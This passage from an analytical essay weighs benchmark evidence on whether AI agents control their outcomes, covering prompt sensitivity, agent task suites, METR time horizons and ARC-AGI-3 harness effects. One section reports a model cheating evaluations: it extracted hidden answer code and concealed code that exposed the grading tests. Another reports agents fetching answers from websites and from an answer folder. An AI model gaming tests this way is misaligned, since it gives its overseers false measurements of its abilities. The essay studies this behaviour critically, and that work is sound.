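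On one set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, scored between 25% and 90% with the shortcut, depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the second model judged the answers, accuracy averaged about 90% and the standard deviation fell to half a point. The researchers conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the evaluation, not the models. They did not rescore the 2023 results, so we can't tell how much of the 76 points would remain.

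A model's average score can stay stable even when its answers to individual questions change. Human annotators checked the model's answers to all 12 wordings of 50 sampled questions from each set. The model was either right under every wording or wrong under every wording on only 73% of the questions. The figure was 52% for a set of very hard science questions. The average hardly moved because the model gained about as many correct answers as it lost when the wording changed.

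One slip in 12 is enough to spoil unanimity, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. A model that answered each question correctly 97.4% of the time, independently of the wording, would be unanimous on 73% of them. But on hard questions, a model that is partly guessing may well guess differently when the options have numbers instead of letters, and its correct guesses would be more like Mike's winning throws than like Nash's free throws.

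Rabanser and colleagues used rougher rewordings that imitate how people type, with abbreviations, missing words and spelling mistakes. GPT-5.5 did at least as well on the reworded airline tasks as on the originals. GPT-5.2 kept only 87% of its original accuracy, which would take it from about 60% to 53%, a drop of roughly two tasks in 26. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy didn't fall either, but it was only 20.5% on the originals, which left little room for a drop.

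The Princeton researchers report averages between 0.76 and 0.96 on this measure across the 15 agents. Most leading models lost little on the airline tasks, but several lost much more on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a customer-service agent has only a few sensible actions to choose from, so it often takes the right one even after a slight misreading. On the open web, a slight misreading can start the agent on a different search, and each later step takes it further off track.

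At least one rewording, however, made the task easier. In one of the researchers' examples, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. In one reworded version, the user mentions France and asks directly about Paris, so the agent can skip two steps of reasoning. If many rewordings helped in this way, the measure would overstate agents' robustness.

The rewordings change the request but not the text before it, so a model might respond well to all of them and still fail on the same request when it follows a long conversation about tax.

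### Different goals and fixed rules

A test with many tasks also provides some evidence of the sensitivity that Bishop requires, because the right result changes from task to task. GAIA questions, for example, have short, specific answers that the agent must match almost exactly, so an agent that gave the same answer to every question would almost never be right. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 62.8% on GAIA is therefore good evidence that its answers depend on what the user asks.

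The airline tasks are a weaker test of this. In some of them, the customer wants a refund that the rules forbid, so the agent should leave the database as it was. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. Because it gets the same result every time, its pass^k on the airline tasks is 38% for any k. An agent that outputs all the data does slightly better, at 40% and 9.6%.

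Shepherd would say that the idle agent has no control, since no plan-state causes its success. But a model that meant to help the customer, got confused and gave up would pass the same tasks, and its plan would be one cause of its giving up. To know how much of GPT-5.5's 79.5% was due to its plans, we would need the idle agent's score on the 26 tasks that Rabanser and colleagues kept. If the idle agent passed 19 of the original 50 tasks, that score could be anything from 0 to 73%.

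The company's rules let us score parts of the plan separately. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check the record of each run for wrong charges or refunds, changes the customer had not approved, skipped identity checks and other violations. Going by the published rates, Claude 3 Haiku had at least one violation in 50 of 78 runs, GPT-5.2 in four and GPT-5.5 in five. Wrong amounts of money were the most common violation across all the models.

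GPT-5.5 failed 16 of its 78 runs, so at least 11 of its failures broke none of these rules. These failures came closer to what the company wanted than refunding the wrong amount would have. But an agent deserves little credit for obeying the rules alone, because an agent that did nothing would presumably obey them too.

An agent's success at getting refunds exactly right is little evidence that a model can control length, format or the last word of a verse. The agent can look up the fare and calculate the refund before it acts, whereas a model that writes a sentence of exactly twelve words without drafting it first has to make it end in the right place as it writes.

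### Whether the agent can tell that it succeeded

Pavese and Beddor's accounts require knowledge as well as success, and the same experiments provide a little evidence about knowledge. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had got the task right. We can check these ratings in two ways. A *well calibrated* agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates 80. An agent that *discriminates* well gives higher ratings to its successes than to its failures.

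On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5's stated confidence differed from its success rate by 11 percentage points on average, while Claude 3 Haiku's differed by 67. GPT-5.5 gave a randomly chosen success a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure about 72% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-5.2 and 41% for Claude 3 Haiku. Random ratings would give 50%. On GAIA, newer models are hardly better than older ones at rating successes above failures, and some of the latest are worse.

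GPT-5.5 therefore has some ability to tell when it has succeeded, but it often can't identify its failures. This result bears more on Beddor and Pavese's 2021 claim about knowing what one is doing than on their later view about knowing the means. The ratings are weak evidence about either, because the agent gives them after it has finished. A golfer who can't see where her ball landed, for example, may still have known how to hit it.

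### Faults and changed surroundings

Rabanser and colleagues made the software that agents rely on fail at random, to test how well the agents recover. The 15 agents on Princeton's list kept between 81% and 100% of their accuracy, and most kept at least 95%.

The test was gentler than it sounds. The researchers' software chose one call in five for a fault, but according to the code they give, it then repeated the call up to three times before the agent saw any problem. The repeats had a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working. The chance that a fault reached the agent on any one call was therefore

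0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

An agent that made 20 such calls during a task would have about a 35% chance of meeting at least one fault. We would expect high scores if most agents seldom had anything to recover from, so these scores are only weak evidence that agents recover well.

When the researchers changed the format of the agents' data, for example by turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM", GPT-5.5 kept 92% of its accuracy on the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 kept 89% and Claude 3 Haiku kept 94%. Unlike the faults, these changes reached the agents directly, so the results are better evidence of flexibility. But the researchers used a medium setting, which left out the irrelevant material that their severe setting adds to the context, so we can't infer how well the agents would ignore distractions.

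We also can't infer how well agents correct their own mistakes. An agent usually gets an error message when a service times out, but if it misreads a refund policy, it has to notice the mistake itself before it can correct it. Inserting a wrong word into a half-written verse would be a closer test of whether it can do this.

### Longer tasks

The research organisation METR measures how long a task a model can manage. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. The model's *50% time horizon* is the time a skilled person needs for tasks at the point where the curve falls to 50%, not the time the model spends on them.

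On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. METR measured a shorter 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2 hours and 42 minutes) but a slightly longer 80% horizon (32 minutes).

If we draw a curve of the kind METR uses through each model's two points, we can estimate horizons for stricter standards:

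p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

Here t is task length, T is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The value of β is about 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.85 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Success-rate required | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 90% (extrapolated) | About 7 minutes | About 12 minutes |
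| 99% (extrapolated) | About 7 seconds | About 45 seconds |

The extrapolated figures are rough, and the last row shouldn't be taken literally. But they show how much a model's apparent control depends on the threshold. According to these curves, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is more reliable than Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks shorter than about 46 minutes and less reliable on longer ones.

Task length can't be the only reason Claude Opus 4.5 fails. If its risk of failing were the same in every minute of a task, its 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, not the actual 27. It must find some fairly short tasks hard and some long ones easy. A single curve doesn't show this, just as pooling sets of circumstances hid what made Shepherd's anxious and tired agent fail.

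The estimates are also very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes. The intervals overlap, so even the models' order at 50% could be wrong. The uncertainty was partly due to a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) later expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

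Time horizons are good evidence that leading models can keep pursuing a goal through long pieces of work, at least some of the time. They don't show that length itself causes failures on longer tasks, because those tasks also differ in other ways. We could test the effect of length by giving a model the same short task at the start of a job and again after hours of other work.

GAIA's three difficulty levels also mix length with difficulty, since the easiest questions need one or two steps and the hardest need six or more. Every model becomes less accurate as the questions get harder, but some become more consistent, probably because they fail the hardest questions every time.

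### Success by a different plan

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

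| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

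Whether we should count cheating as failure or success depends on what the model was trying to do. It is a failure if the model planned to solve the task within the rules, because cheating departs from that plan, and a success if the model planned to get a passing mark by any means. Neither piece of cheating looks like an accident, such as a tremor that happens to hit a glass. To hide code in its submission that would expose the tests, the model had to take several suitable steps in the right order. It may therefore have had a good deal of control over what it did, even though it was not doing what the tester asked.

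Discarding the runs in which the model cheated is closest to what Harding and Sharadin recommend, since a model that cheats is arguably not trying to do the task. But it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the model's true horizon could have been anywhere from 13 hours to more than a year.

Researchers might find out which plan the model was following by changing how they word the task. METR thinks that prompts can affect how often a model cheats. If a clear warning that cheating would not count made the model solve tasks honestly again, that would suggest it wanted a result the tester would accept. If it kept cheating and hid it more carefully, that would suggest it planned to get the mark without doing the work. METR could also read the model's written reasoning, though such reasoning doesn't always guide what a model does.

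Cheating can also go unnoticed in a success rate, because an agent that copies the population of Paris from an answer key gives the same reply as one that looks it up. When Princeton's researchers checked their GAIA tests, they found many runs in which an agent had gone straight to a website with the answers. The software also gave agents access to a folder with the correct answer to each question. The researchers blocked these routes before running the tests for the final version of their paper.

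### The software around the model

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general intelligence, gives AI models a set of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so a model has to work out both by trying things. People can solve all of the games. A model's score depends on both the share of games it wins and how few actions it needs compared with human players.

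In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of scores for the same model. For the first, ARC Prize used its standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. For the second, it used features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can still use them.

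| Reasoning effort | Standard software | OpenAI's features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard software, the model's score depends heavily on how much it reasons, although it scores higher with no reasoning than with a little. With OpenAI's features, the score hardly depends on reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model scores higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning than with the standard software and maximum reasoning.

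OpenAI had reported the same effect before Astra's release. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it says that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled the model's scores. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first. This is OpenAI's own result, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra make it believable.

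TNW explains that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from the standard software, on which Astra scored 62.7%. This is a large improvement. Many people, including TNW by its own admission, instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from different software. That wider gap reflects a change of software as well as a change of model.

Shepherd's theory gives no reason to prefer either score, because each measures control in stated conditions. If the agent is the network alone, the standard software is the better choice for comparing Astra with other companies' models, though it makes the network play without its thoughts from earlier moves, relying only on its notes. If the agent is the network together with its usual software, a test that takes away its memory measures a damaged version of the agent, and the score of 62.7% is like Bill's success rate when he has to throw in thick gloves.

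ARC Prize still thinks that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with the standard software. It also warns that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. A near-perfect score is therefore strong evidence that Astra can achieve unfamiliar goals in unfamiliar games, but weaker evidence that it can do work in which the obstacles keep changing.

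Astra's notes are evidence that a current model makes plans of its own. A user's instruction can't supply the plan in these games, because the model has to discover the goal. ARC Prize describes notes in which Astra recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the steps it meant to take. One note lists, in order, three changes to make to parts of a mechanism. That note has much of the structure of Brand's triple, since it contains types of action and an order among them.

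Astra built tools for particular games when it had separate software that let it write and run programs. In a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to predict where the guards would go and another to check those predictions against what happened. An agent that does this can notice its own mistakes without waiting for an error message, an ability the tests with simulated faults didn't require. But ARC Prize gives this only as an example and doesn't report how often the checks led Astra to correct a mistake.

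The notes may also only record what the model would have done anyway, like many of the written plans that Oota and colleagues studied. This would be fairly easy to test with ARC Prize's standard software, because the notes are the only thing the model can choose to carry forward. A tester could swap two steps in a note, or replace its goal with another possible in the same game, and see whether Astra's next moves changed to match.
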